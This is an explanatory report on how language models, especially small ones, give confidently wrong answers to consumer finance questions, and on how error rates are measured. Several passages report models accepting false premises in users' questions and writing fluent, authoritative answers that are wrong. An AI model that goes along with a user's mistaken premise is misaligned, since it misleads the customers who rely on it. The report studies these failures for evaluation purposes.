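
A loan at a flat interest rate costs borrowers much more than one at the same reducing-balance rate. A flat rate applies to the original loan for the whole term, even though the customer repays part of it along the way. A reducing-balance rate applies only to what the customer still owes. On £10,000 repaid monthly over three years, the interest is £1,500 at a flat 5% and about £790 at a reducing-balance 5%.

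| | 5% flat | 5% reducing balance |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | £319.44 | £299.71 |
| Total interest | £1,500 | £790 |
| Nominal yearly rate on the balance owed | 9.3% | 5% |

On average, the customer owes only a little over half of the £10,000 during the three years, so the flat rate nearly doubles when restated as an APR. Consumer-credit rules in the UK and the US use the APR for comparing loans because it accounts for the falling balance. A customer who trusts the wrong answer in the table pays £710 more than expected.

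Applying the wrong formula or rule is the most common error in the test that most closely matches consumers' questions. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,800 questions from 27 real credit-card agreements and examined 50 wrong answers by GPT-OSS-120B. In 35 of them, the model applied a wrong formula or contract rule, such as calculating simple interest when the agreement specified compound interest, or applying the purchase rate to a cash advance. Only seven contained a numerical error. The smallest model of known size in the test has 20 billion parameters, so the results don't cover small models directly. In *FinanceReasoning*, formula errors became more frequent as problems got harder, while the frequency of calculation errors barely changed.

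*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes small models in its tests on personal-finance questions about the time value of money and interest-rate mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model each got 33% right, while six closed models scored between 56% and 100%. The exact figures are unreliable, because every score is a multiple of one eighteenth, so the topic probably has just 18 questions, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored lower than the 12-billion one, at 22%. But the gap between the small models and the best closed ones is too wide to put down to chance.

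### Choosing between two loans

The time value of money is the idea that a pound paid later is less of a burden than a pound paid now, because the borrower can invest it in the meantime. Suppose a customer needs £10,000 and can borrow for one year at 10%, or for 20 years at 1% with equal annual payments. The yearly payment on the second loan is

10,000 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01^−20) = £554.15

| | 1 year at 10% | 20 years at 1% |
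|---|---|---|
| Payments | one of £11,000 | 20 of £554.15 |
| Total interest | £1,000 | £1,083 |
| Value of the payments today, at 5% | £10,476 | £6,906 |

The one-year loan charges £83 less in total interest, but the longer loan is cheaper after discounting. At 5%, the single payment of £11,000 on the one-year loan is worth 11,000 / 1.05, or £10,476, today. On the longer loan, the first payment is worth £528 today and the last £209, and all 20 together are worth £6,906.

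The customer can check this without discounting. After a year, the borrower with the long loan pays £554 instead of £11,000 and has £10,446 left over. Putting £6,697 of that into an account at 5% covers all 19 remaining payments and leaves £3,749.

The discount rate hardly affects the choice, because the one-year loan is cheaper only if the customer's money would earn less than about 0.08% a year, though no lender is likely to offer a 20-year loan at 1%. A customer who would spend the spare cash may still prefer to be free of debt after a year. By the definitions used so far, the confident error is the claim that the short loan costs less because the interest adds up to less, not the recommendation itself.

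Smith (2024), in *LLMs Can’t Be Trusted for Financial Advice*, gave 11 prompts to three models and found frequent mistakes in arithmetic and reasoning. In March 2025, Smith, Valentina Liberman and Isaac Warshaw put 12 questions to four models, as described in *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (Mind Matters, 2025). An answer earned one point if both the analysis and the calculations were right, and half a point if only the analysis was. ChatGPT-4o scored 5 out of 12, DeepSeek-V2 scored 4, Grok 3 Beta scored 3 and Gemini 2 scored 1.5. The models seldom took the time value of money into account.

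One question concerned a $999.99 television on a rent-to-own plan of 12 monthly payments of $175.50. The APR is 166% if the first payment falls a month after purchase. DeepSeek divided the extra cost by the price and gave 110.6%, the flat-rate mistake described above. Grok gave 187%, apparently taken from similar schemes, and Gemini gave no rate. ChatGPT's estimate was "likely over 100% APR".

Smith, Liberman and Warshaw count all four answers as flawed. That is harsh on ChatGPT's estimate, which was vague but true, and anyone who dropped the plan because of any of the four answers would have been better off. The post describes a single round of questions that they graded themselves, so small differences between the scores mean little, but the low scores overall are harder to dismiss.

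Later models improved at arithmetic first. In August 2025, according to Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025), Smith asked GPT-5 whether to borrow $24,000 for a car over one year at 10% or over 20 years at 1%. It compared the total interest and recommended the one-year loan, although the longer loan is better for anyone who can earn more than 0.48%. With monthly payments, this break-even rate is higher than in the example above. For Mind Matters' *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (2025), he asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a $1,200 refrigerator loan. After he specified the payment schedule, both got the payments about right but still ignored the time value of money.

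GPT-5 could apply the method, though. David Stein, the host of the podcast Money for The Rest of Us, repeated the car question in October 2025, and the model kept recommending the one-year loan when he questioned it. After he pasted in Smith's objection, it discounted both loans at 5%, calculated present values of $24,679 and $16,451, and changed its recommendation. With monthly payments, the correct values are about $24,650 and $16,720, and the differences are too small to affect the choice. A customer who didn't already know about discounting would have had no reason to raise the objection.

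Results from that period also varied between attempts. Mind Matters' *Large Language Models* (2025) describes a machine that pays $1 a year for ten years, to be valued at a required return of 11%. The figure in the question, $3.52, is the value of a single $10 payment at the end of the ten years. The machine is worth more, about $5.89, because most of the money arrives sooner. Five chatbots answered the question twice each, and four of the ten answers were right. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 each got it right once and wrong once.

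None of these posts covers a model from 2026. Closed models scored 56–100% on time-value questions in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation*, which suggests that the best of them now handle most such problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the most consistent, often close to perfect on the main topics. The small models' score of 33% looks closer to how chatbots performed in early 2025. A bank that runs an 8-billion-parameter model should probably expect it to compare loans by total interest unless a test shows otherwise.

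### Right formula, wrong arithmetic

The constructed savings answer uses the correct method but swaps two digits, giving £10,470.42 instead of £10,407.42 as the balance after a year on £10,000 at 4%, compounded monthly. The error makes the account look better than one that pays 4.5% once a year, which would grow to £10,450. A customer who chooses the 4% account because of this error earns about £43 less interest over the year.

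Real errors can be as basic as a wrong sum. In the March 2025 test, Grok added $3,700 in rent to $200 in utilities and got $4,900. Smaller errors are easier to miss because the rest of the answer is correct. *RusFinChain* scores how closely a model's steps match a reference solution, and one answer scored 0.85 out of 1 despite a wrong final figure.

Rounding too early has a similar effect. *XFinBench* (2025) lists early rounding and wrong or incomplete formulas as the two main causes of wrong calculations by OpenAI's o1 model. For a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years at 5%, the monthly rate is 0.4167%, which gives a payment of £1,169.18. Rounding the rate to 0.42% gives £1,173.85, a difference of £4.67 a month, or about £1,400 over the whole term.

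Arithmetic errors are the easiest kind to remove. Hiray and colleagues had models write a short program for each calculation instead of working it out in text, which prevents arithmetic mistakes but doesn't correct a wrong formula. With answers within 5% of the right figure counted as correct, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, and the best model still got about a fifth of the questions wrong.

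Weaker models also make up inputs. *FinChain* (2025) compared six models on 200 questions and found that the stronger ones failed mainly on arithmetic and concepts, while the weaker ones added steps that the question didn't support. The model Finance-Qwen assumed that a company had 500 million shares and used that number to value it. A bank's assistant would make the same kind of error if it calculated an overdraft using a fee that the customer never mentioned and the bank doesn't charge.

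### Rules from another year or country

The three-day cancellation rule in the table comes from US law, which gives borrowers three business days to cancel certain loans secured on their home. UK law gives customers 14 days to withdraw from most personal loans, though they must then repay the money with the interest that has built up. A UK customer who finds a cheaper loan on day five and is wrongly told it is too late to switch would be left with the more expensive loan for its full term.

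An outdated figure appears even in the one question that all four chatbots answered correctly in the March 2025 test. A parent who expected to pay $45,000 a year in college costs asked about tax strategy, and each chatbot recommended paying the college directly, which avoids the limit on tax-free gifts. The post gives that limit as $18,000, the 2024 figure, but it had risen to $19,000 in January 2025. It isn't clear whether the chatbots or the graders supplied the old number. The recommendation was sound either way, but a parent who gave cash up to the stated limit would have given $1,000 less than the actual limit.

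Small models seem especially weak on rules like these. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation*, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma each got 20% of the income-tax planning questions right, compared with 40–100% for the closed models. That fits the evidence that models lose rarely stated facts first as they get smaller, although the published scores don't separate answers based on outdated rules from other mistakes.

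### "Sometimes" turned into "always"

Financial rules have many exceptions, which short explanations tend to omit. One agreement quoted by Hiray and colleagues sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus anything overdue or above the credit limit. If the balance is under $15, the customer must pay all of it. The constructed answer, "2% of the balance", is right only when the balance is at least $750 and nothing is overdue or above the limit. A customer who owes $400 and follows it pays $8 instead of $15, which can trigger a late-payment fee.

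Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and found that 27 missed a condition of this kind. They also found that having to compare amounts, as in "whichever is greater", cut GPT-OSS-120B's odds of answering correctly by about 74%. Such clauses are most common in rules about penalties, low balances and restricted accounts, so the errors most affect customers who are short of money.

Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that AI advice encourages people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they age, but often fails to adjust properly when someone loses their job.

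Another example involves the stop order, often called a stop-loss, which tells a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level. The order then becomes a market order, which sells at the best price available. The SEC warns investors that the stop price is a trigger and not a guaranteed sale price. A constructed wrong answer is "With a stop-loss at $90, you can't get less than $90 a share", which holds only while the price moves in small steps.

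Suppose a customer owns 200 shares trading at $100 and sets a stop at $90. The company announces bad results overnight and the shares open at $75. The shares sell at about $75, and the customer receives about $15,000 instead of the expected $18,000. A stop-limit order lets the customer set a minimum price, but if the market stays below it, the shares don't sell.

### False premises

In the last row of the table, the customer's question contains the mistake: "The Bank of England cut rates last week, so when will my five-year fixed rate go down?" A fixed rate stays the same until the fixed period ends, whatever happens to Bank Rate. An assistant that replies with a date has accepted the false premise, and the customer may budget for a lower payment that never comes. The consumer group Which? tested chatbots with the same kind of false premise when it asked about an ISA allowance (the yearly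 limit on tax-free saving) that was £5,000 too high.

Questions with false premises are common outside tests. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses questions that people posted to a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters answered these as fluently as sound questions. Asking a model directly about the premise helped little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84.

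Small models differ widely in how often they accept a false premise. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, put 110 false-premise questions to Apple's on-device model of about 3 billion parameters. It answered 69% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The figure was 26% for Gemma 3 4B, 13% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7% for Ministral 3B. The questions were about general knowledge. The grader identified corrections by matching set phrases, so it may have missed some that were worded differently. This could shift the figures somewhat but is unlikely to explain such a large gap between models of similar size.

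A task can also contain a false premise. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) includes an instruction to analyse how continuous Federal Reserve rate cuts pushed Bitcoin past $200,000 in 2024. Bitcoin peaked at about $108,000 that year, and the cuts began only in September. The paper reports that routine requests like this suppress corrections that a model has the knowledge to make. A customer who asks for help drafting a complaint that the bank hasn't lowered their fixed rate may therefore get a well-written letter, and learn only from the bank's reply that a fixed rate doesn't fall when market rates do.

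## How error rates are measured and what tests have found

A loan payment has one correct figure, so a program can mark a model's answer by comparing it with that figure. An explanation of why a fixed rate stays the same can be correct in many different wordings, so evaluators have to decide how to mark it, and their decision can change the measured error rate severalfold.

### Reference answers and rating scales

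Graders usually compare the model's answer with a reference answer that an expert has written or approved. If a customer asks what happens to bonds when interest rates rise, the reference might be "When market interest rates rise, the prices of existing bonds fall." Graders mark the model's answer right or wrong, or rate it on a scale, often from 1 to 5.

A rating scale gives an error rate only after the tester picks a cut-off. Suppose 100 answers receive 60 fives, 25 fours, 10 threes and 5 lower ratings. The error rate is 5% if only ratings below 3 count as wrong, 15% if threes count too, and 40% if anything short of full marks does. On an accuracy scale, an answer can also lose marks for leaving something out or for stating something false, but only a false statement can be a confident error.

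The answer key used to grade a model is sometimes wrong. A Substack writer, theagenticanalyst, checked the answer keys for a 220-question finance benchmark and found faults in 163 of them. In 75 cases, the fault would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 66%. This is one person's audit, and the benchmark includes analysts' tasks such as financial modelling.

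### How one changed word escapes notice

Marking by hand is slow, so researchers often have software compare each answer with the reference. The simplest programs count shared words. One common score is

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Here are two constructed answers, scored against the 11-word reference on bond prices:

| Answer | Shared words | Overlap | Correct? |
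|---|---|---|---|
| "When market interest rates rise, the prices of existing bonds rise." | 10 | 0.91 | No |
| "Existing bonds lose value if rates go up." | 3 | 0.32 | Yes |

The wrong answer scores almost three times as high as the right one, because it differs from the reference by a single word.

A more advanced method allows for different wordings. Software turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which it has learned from how words occur together in large collections of text. It then compares the two lists, a and b:

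cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is close to 1 for texts with closely related meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. *Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" and "dog", which can score as similar because both are nouns for pets. "Rise" and "fall" are also related, since both describe what prices do. Embeddings of whole sentences can pick up some of the difference, but the score still measures how related two texts are, so a statement and its opposite can score as similar.

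### Splitting an answer into claims

Another approach is to check an explanation piece by piece. Suppose a UK customer asks about fixed-term savings, and the assistant replies: "A fixed-term account pays the same rate until the term ends. You usually can't withdraw early without a penalty. If the bank fails, you're covered up to £85,000. The limit applies to each bank separately."

The grader first rewrites the reply as claims that make sense on their own, so "the limit" in the last sentence becomes "the UK deposit protection limit". The grader then checks each claim against a trusted source. Three of the four claims are true. The third claim is false because it gives the limit that applied before December 2025. The error rate is therefore 25% of claims, or 100% of answers if one false claim makes the whole answer wrong.

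*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023) was an early application of this method to financial questions. Kang and Liu asked Llama 2 and GPT models to explain financial terms, then checked the claims against Wikipedia. Those models are now several generations old, but the method is still useful because it shows which claims are wrong.

Claim splitting has two weaknesses. The first is that padding an answer improves its score. If the assistant adds four harmless true sentences, the share of false claims falls from 25% to 12.5%, but the customer still has the wrong limit. The second is that the method misses omissions, because it checks only the claims the assistant made. To catch omissions, the grader needs a checklist of points that every good answer must contain.

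The error rate measured with a checklist depends on how strict the scoring is. Suppose each answer must cover eight points, and a model gets each one right 93% of the time, independently of the others. Scored point by point, its error rate is 7%. If an answer passes only when all eight points are right, 0.93^8, or 56%, of answers pass, and the error rate is 44%. The strict rule suits a bank that wants to know whether customers receive everything they need, but it greatly overstates how often the model tells them something untrue.

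### AI judges

Testers with thousands of answers to mark often use an AI judge. This is a language model that takes the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer and marking instructions, and returns a verdict. Unlike a similarity score, it can detect that "rise" contradicts "fall". But the judge also makes mistakes, which affect the measured error rate.

Let e be the true share of wrong answers, s the share of wrong answers that the judge catches, and c the share of right answers that it passes. The judge then reports an error rate of

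reported rate = e · s + (1 − e) · (1 − c)

If 6% of answers are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of those and passes 95% of the right ones, it reports 0.048 + 0.047, or 9.5%. About half of the answers it fails are correct. Testers who know s and c can recover the true rate:

e = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06

Experts mark a sample of the same answers by hand to estimate s and c. These values may also differ between kinds of error. For example, a judge that learned the old deposit limit in training might mark "£85,000" as correct unless the reference gives the new figure, even if it catches nearly every answer that reverses cause and effect.

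### The FCA's pilot with financial definitions

A pilot by Ahmed and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published in May 2025, is unusually useful because it applied both expert ratings and similarity scores to the same explanations. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at temperature 0, write a simple definition and an example for each of 241 finance and economics terms. They took the terms from glossaries by the Plain English Campaign and the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis.

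The researchers told both models to act as a financial literacy teacher, write as if to an eight-year-old in the UK, and avoid giving financial advice. They combined this general instruction with each of three prompts. The first only asked the model to explain each term, the second asked it to simplify, summarise and define the term, and the third added 20 worked examples.

Two members of the FCA's staff rated the output of each combination of model and prompt from 1 to 5. The researchers used separate scales for accuracy and for absence of misinformation to distinguish definitions that left out something important from those that contained something false. The table gives the share of ratings that were 4 or 5.

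| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Absence of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, minimal | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5, simplify and define | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4, minimal | 94.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4, simplify and define | 82.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 92.5% | 96.3% |

The share of low ratings ranged from about 4% to 18% for accuracy but never exceeded about 6% for misinformation. For GPT-4 with the second prompt, the shares were 17.8% and 4.2% respectively, so most of its low accuracy ratings probably reflect omissions. The misinformation figures are closer to a rate of confident errors, though the pilot didn't measure the models' confidence.

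GPT-4's apparently poor result of 82.2% may be partly due to strict raters. Ahmed and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the models or the prompts after allowing for differences between raters and between terms. Several raters also said the scoring was subjective and hard to keep consistent. In the main research note, Ahmed and colleagues put the share of 4s and 5s at over 90% on all criteria, which is generous given that the lowest figure for avoiding jargon was 72.9%.

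The faulty definitions were mostly incomplete or too narrow. One explained "contracting in" without mentioning pensions, the only context in which the term has its financial meaning. Another described direct deposit as if it were used only for wages. Poor examples often presented an occasional outcome as a certain one, such as a lender seizing the car whenever a borrower defaults on a car loan.

Asking for simple language also caused errors. One definition implied that the money on a debit card is "magic", and another explained compound interest using "money fruit", although interest doesn't build up the way a replanted crop does. Asking for text at an eight-year-old's reading level, rather than text addressed to a child, didn't remove the childish imagery. Banks often want simple explanations, so they need to check accuracy again after changing the reading level.

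Even the worked examples in the third prompt simplify too much. In one of them, someone who borrows £100 at an APR of 10% has to pay back £110 after a year. That is correct for a single repayment at the end of the year, but a borrower who repays in 12 equal monthly instalments at the same APR pays back about £105.26 in total. A model that applies the example's calculation to an ordinary instalment loan could overstate the interest by almost £5 per £100 borrowed.

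Similarity scores were a poor indicator of these faults. The average cosine similarity to the glossary definitions was between 0.64 and 0.67 for every combination of model and prompt. Similarity had no meaningful link with the total human score and only a weak link with accuracy. A rise of 0.1 in similarity was associated with a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of an average accuracy rating of at least 4. The raters could see the same definitions, which may partly explain this link.

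Ahmed and colleagues also examined cases where the two methods disagreed. In 15 cases, the raters gave at least 19 points out of 20 to a definition with a similarity score in the bottom tenth, often because it explained the term well but in a different way from the reference. In another six, the definition was close to the reference but the raters gave it 16 points or fewer. A bank that filtered explanations by similarity would therefore discard some that raters scored highly and keep some that they scored lower.

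These results come from hosted models that were released in 2023 and are larger than the ones discussed here. Definitions of common terms are also among the easier questions for a small model, because they appear so often in the training text. A small model might do almost as well on "interest rate" and much worse on "contracting in", but the pilot can't confirm either guess.

In a second pilot, with 9,305 UK adults, 49% of those who read ordinary questions and answers chose the right savings account, compared with about 37% of those who had only a chatbot with replies a model had written in advance. People who had seen the chatbot were still more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

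### The Which? tests

In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel (Laughlin, *Can you trust AI?*). Google's search summaries appeared for only 28 of the questions, so the test produced 228 responses. Experts at Which? marked each response for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility.

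TechRound lists the overall scores as 71% for Perplexity, 70% for Google's search summaries, 69% for Gemini, 68% for Copilot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. These are not factual accuracy rates, because answers were also marked on how clear and helpful they were. Three of the four subjects also have nothing to do with money.

The false-premise question is more informative than the overall scores. The testers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice based on the wrong figure, which could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it. Meta AI had the lowest overall score, so ranking the tools by average marks doesn't show which ones best resist false premises. But a single question can't establish how often any of the tools makes this mistake.

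A second test, in 2026, covered only personal finance. Which? put 15 questions to the free versions of five tools and gave each answer up to 20 marks for accuracy. Gemini averaged 67%, Copilot 66%, Google's search summaries 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58%. The testers chose popular search topics, cleared the browser between questions, and had a specialist in each subject mark the answers, as the data journalist Josh Wilson explained to Rowe, in *Can AI replace financial advice?*

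The tools did best on questions with settled, easily found answers, such as how equity release works, and worse where facts change or depend on the country. Copilot and Google's summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT named a savings product that doesn't exist. When the testers asked about travel insurance without mentioning that they were in the UK, both ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period insurers look back for medical conditions. UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years.

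Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own test with search switched on had produced different results. Wilson replied that any user could get the same answers as Which?, and that even one bad answer in 20 could harm many people. He is right that the test shows such errors happen, but Google's objection still applies to the scores. Each question is worth 20 of the 300 accuracy marks, so one answer dropping from full marks to none would lower a tool's score by 6.7 percentage points, and only 9 points separate the best and worst tools.

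All of these tools made outdated claims even though they can search the web. A small model that answers from memory on a phone can't look anything up.

### Saturn's 121 questions

The largest recent test of consumer money questions comes from Saturn, a UK company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) covers 18 models and 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. The testers asked each question five times. One model had been retired by then, and the other 17 gave wrong or incomplete answers 57% of the time on average.

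Saturn has a commercial interest in this result because bad answers from general chatbots make specialist software look better. Its chief executive has also called for the FCA to regulate AI, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, notes the company's stake in such rules but treats coverage by more than a dozen outlets as independent corroboration, which would require repeating Saturn's test rather than reporting its figures. Saturn's public summary credits its "domain team" with the testing but does not state whether people or an AI judge marked the answers.

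The marking rule accounts for much of the 57%. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, according to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. Randall also gives the shares of several kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% |
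| Required figure, limit or deadline missing | 18.4% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% |
| All other kinds | 36.1% |

The first two rows are omissions and make up 55.5% of the failures. Invented and outdated rules are false statements and make up 8.4%. The last row includes calculation mistakes, which are also false statements, and missing risk warnings, which are not. If each failed answer had one main fault, that fault was a false statement in somewhere between 5% (8.4% of 57%) and 25% (44.5% of 57%) of all answers. Both are well below the headline figure, but 5% would still be serious for a bank with thousands of customers asking about pensions.

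Some of the false statements could have cost users money. Chen reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model, gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score, and a Claude model invented a student loan exemption for graduates who move abroad. Randall adds that the wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as the right ones. The published results include no measure of how sure the models were, so the errors can be called confident only in tone.

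The models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. They passed 12% of the time on hard questions, where several tax rules interact and the answer needs exact figures. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99% of the hard questions. The easiest questions are closest to what a bank's assistant explains, and almost half of the answers to them were incomplete or contained an error.

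For small models, the most relevant results are those for low-cost ones:

| Model or group | Wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best overall | 39% |
| Paid models, average | 49% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna at its maximum setting, the best free model | 56% |
| Free models, average | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

The gap between the two free models is 26 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the free and paid averages, so whether a model is free is a poor predictor of how well it will do. The Haiku result is a warning for banks considering inexpensive models, but Haiku's size is unpublished, so the result can't replace a test of an 8-billion-parameter model.

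### How far chance can move an error rate

Suppose a bank draws 200 customer questions at random, has an expert mark its assistant's answers, and finds 12 wrong. The measured error rate is 6%. Another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different figure, so the bank needs a range. For a measured rate p from n answers, the Wilson interval is

(p + z² / 2n ± z · √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n)

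where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the range is about 3.5% to 10.2%. If the bank repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

| Wrong answers | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0–1.9% |
| 12 of 200 | 6% | 3.5–10.2% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% |
| 48 of 800 | 6% | 4.6–7.9% |

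A model that answers all 200 questions in a test correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 2%. Halving the width of the uncertainty range around an error rate takes about four times as many questions.

Testing two models on the same questions allows a more precise comparison than looking at their separate ranges. Suppose model A gets 12 of the 200 questions wrong and model B gets 20 wrong. Both fail on five of the questions, A alone fails on seven, and B alone fails on 15. Only the 22 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 15 would occur about 13% of the time, so the bank has only weak grounds for preferring A.

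Repeating a question adds less precision to a model's result than asking a new one. Saturn collected more than 10,000 responses, but each model faced only 121 different questions. In the worst case, a model's five replies to each question all pass or all fail, so its result rests on 121 independent observations. The ranges would then be 74–88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 47–65% for ChatGPT-5.6 Luna. The gap between them is too large to be due to chance. The five attempts also show how much a model's answers vary from one customer to the next.

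Small samples also limit what testers can learn about an AI judge. If experts mark 200 answers and find 12 wrong, testers can use only those 12 to measure the share of wrong answers the judge catches. If the judge catches ten of them, its true catch rate might be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

These ranges don't account for marking errors or a biased choice of questions. A tester who picks difficult pension questions will get a high error rate, and asking more questions like these will narrow the range without correcting the bias.

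### Results for models of known size

Wang and Brorsson ran the broadest test of small models on financial tasks, covering 27 models and 20 datasets. A test this broad helps in choosing a model to process documents. Collections of financial datasets usually consist of tasks such as labelling the tone of a headline, picking company names out of a filing, or calculating a figure from a company's accounts, as in the FinQA benchmark. A model can label headlines accurately without being able to explain to a customer why a savings rate has changed.

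Tests of financial vocabulary are closer to what customers ask. Bhatia, Nagoudi and colleagues (2024) built FinTral, a financial model based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. In one of their tests, models had to choose the right definition of a term from several options. Multiple-choice answers are easier to mark than free text, but guessing inflates the score. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the terms and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k) / 4 on average, so a score of 70% means it knows about 60%. Recognising a good definition is also easier than writing one. A model could pick the right meaning of "discount rate" from a list and still apply the wrong one to a customer's pension.

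The personal-finance questions in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* are closer still. The two small models scored 33% on time-value questions, probably six right out of 18, which gives a range of 16% to 56%. That range is far too wide for a bank to know whether its 8-billion-parameter model would get a fifth of such questions right or half of them.

The two banking assistants that Lyngkhoi and colleagues built are the closest to the use this report covers, but their published scores measure similarity to reference texts. The FCA's pilot is a good reason not to convert those scores into an error rate.

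Pandey and colleagues asked four small models 110 false-premise questions, which is enough to show some real differences in how often a model accepts a false premise with high stated confidence.

| Model | Premises confidently accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model, about 3 billion parameters | 69% | 60–77% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26% | 19–35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 8–20% |
| Ministral 3B | 7% | 4–14% |

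Apple's model is clearly worse than the other three on these questions, but the order of Llama and Ministral could easily be due to chance. Percentages from general-knowledge questions don't carry over to questions about ISA allowances or fixed-rate mortgages. The gap between models of nearly the same size probably still matters for banks, because it means they can't predict from a parameter count how often an assistant will confidently accept a customer's mistake.

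## Signals in the model's own answers: stated confidence and repeated sampling

An error rate shows how many of an assistant's answers are wrong, but not which ones. To hold back a wrong answer, a bank needs a signal that its software can check before the customer sees the answer. Some signals, such as tone, hedging and length, are already in the text and require no extra output from the model. A confidence figure takes a few extra tokens. Asking the model the same question five times takes about five times the computing power, but it has best separated right from wrong answers in small models.

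### Tone and the trust it earns

Models seldom hedge unless a prompt asks them to, so Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou had three models include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure" in each answer to exam questions (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025). The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was about equally accurate whether its phrase expressed weak, moderate or strong confidence. In English, 38% of the answers it gave with strong confidence were wrong, compared with 11% for GPT-4o.

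They then tested how people respond to such phrases. Bilingual participants, 45 for each of three languages besides English, saw hard geography questions with the opening words of a model's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. On average, they relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. Multiplying the English reliance rate (66%) by Llama's 38% error rate suggests that about 25% of its strongly worded answers would be both wrong and trusted. That estimate combines results from two different sets of questions. The participants also saw only the opening words, whereas a bank customer would see the whole reply and might notice an odd figure.

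People relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on phrases expressing strong confidence, and a banking assistant normally writes in plain statements. Hedges reduced reliance, but if a bank made an 8-billion-parameter model hedge more, customers would probably lose trust in its right and wrong answers about equally.

Software that counts hedges can misjudge answers in a similar way. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a correct answer from DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, to a question about how to bring on a sneeze. The hedge-based method gave the answer a low score because it included "I think" and "not completely confident", although repeated samples all gave the same right answer.

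The length of a model's answer helps detect errors only on some questions. A model usually writes more when a calculation is hard, so long working can point to a likely mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 for length on one benchmark, but found that the usefulness of length depended on the answer format. Length might help flag a doubtful repayment schedule, but it can't flag an outdated deposit protection limit, because "£85,000" takes no more words than "£120,000".

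### Stated confidence

Small models nearly always give a figure close to 100% when asked how confident they are. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and requested a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the figures were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a figure below 50. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the few lower figures accounted for nearly all of that separation.

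Cacioli also tried asking for confidence in ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". That prompt reduced accuracy from 59–76% to below 5% in five of the seven models. A bank that changes how it asks a model for confidence therefore also has to retest the accuracy of the answers.

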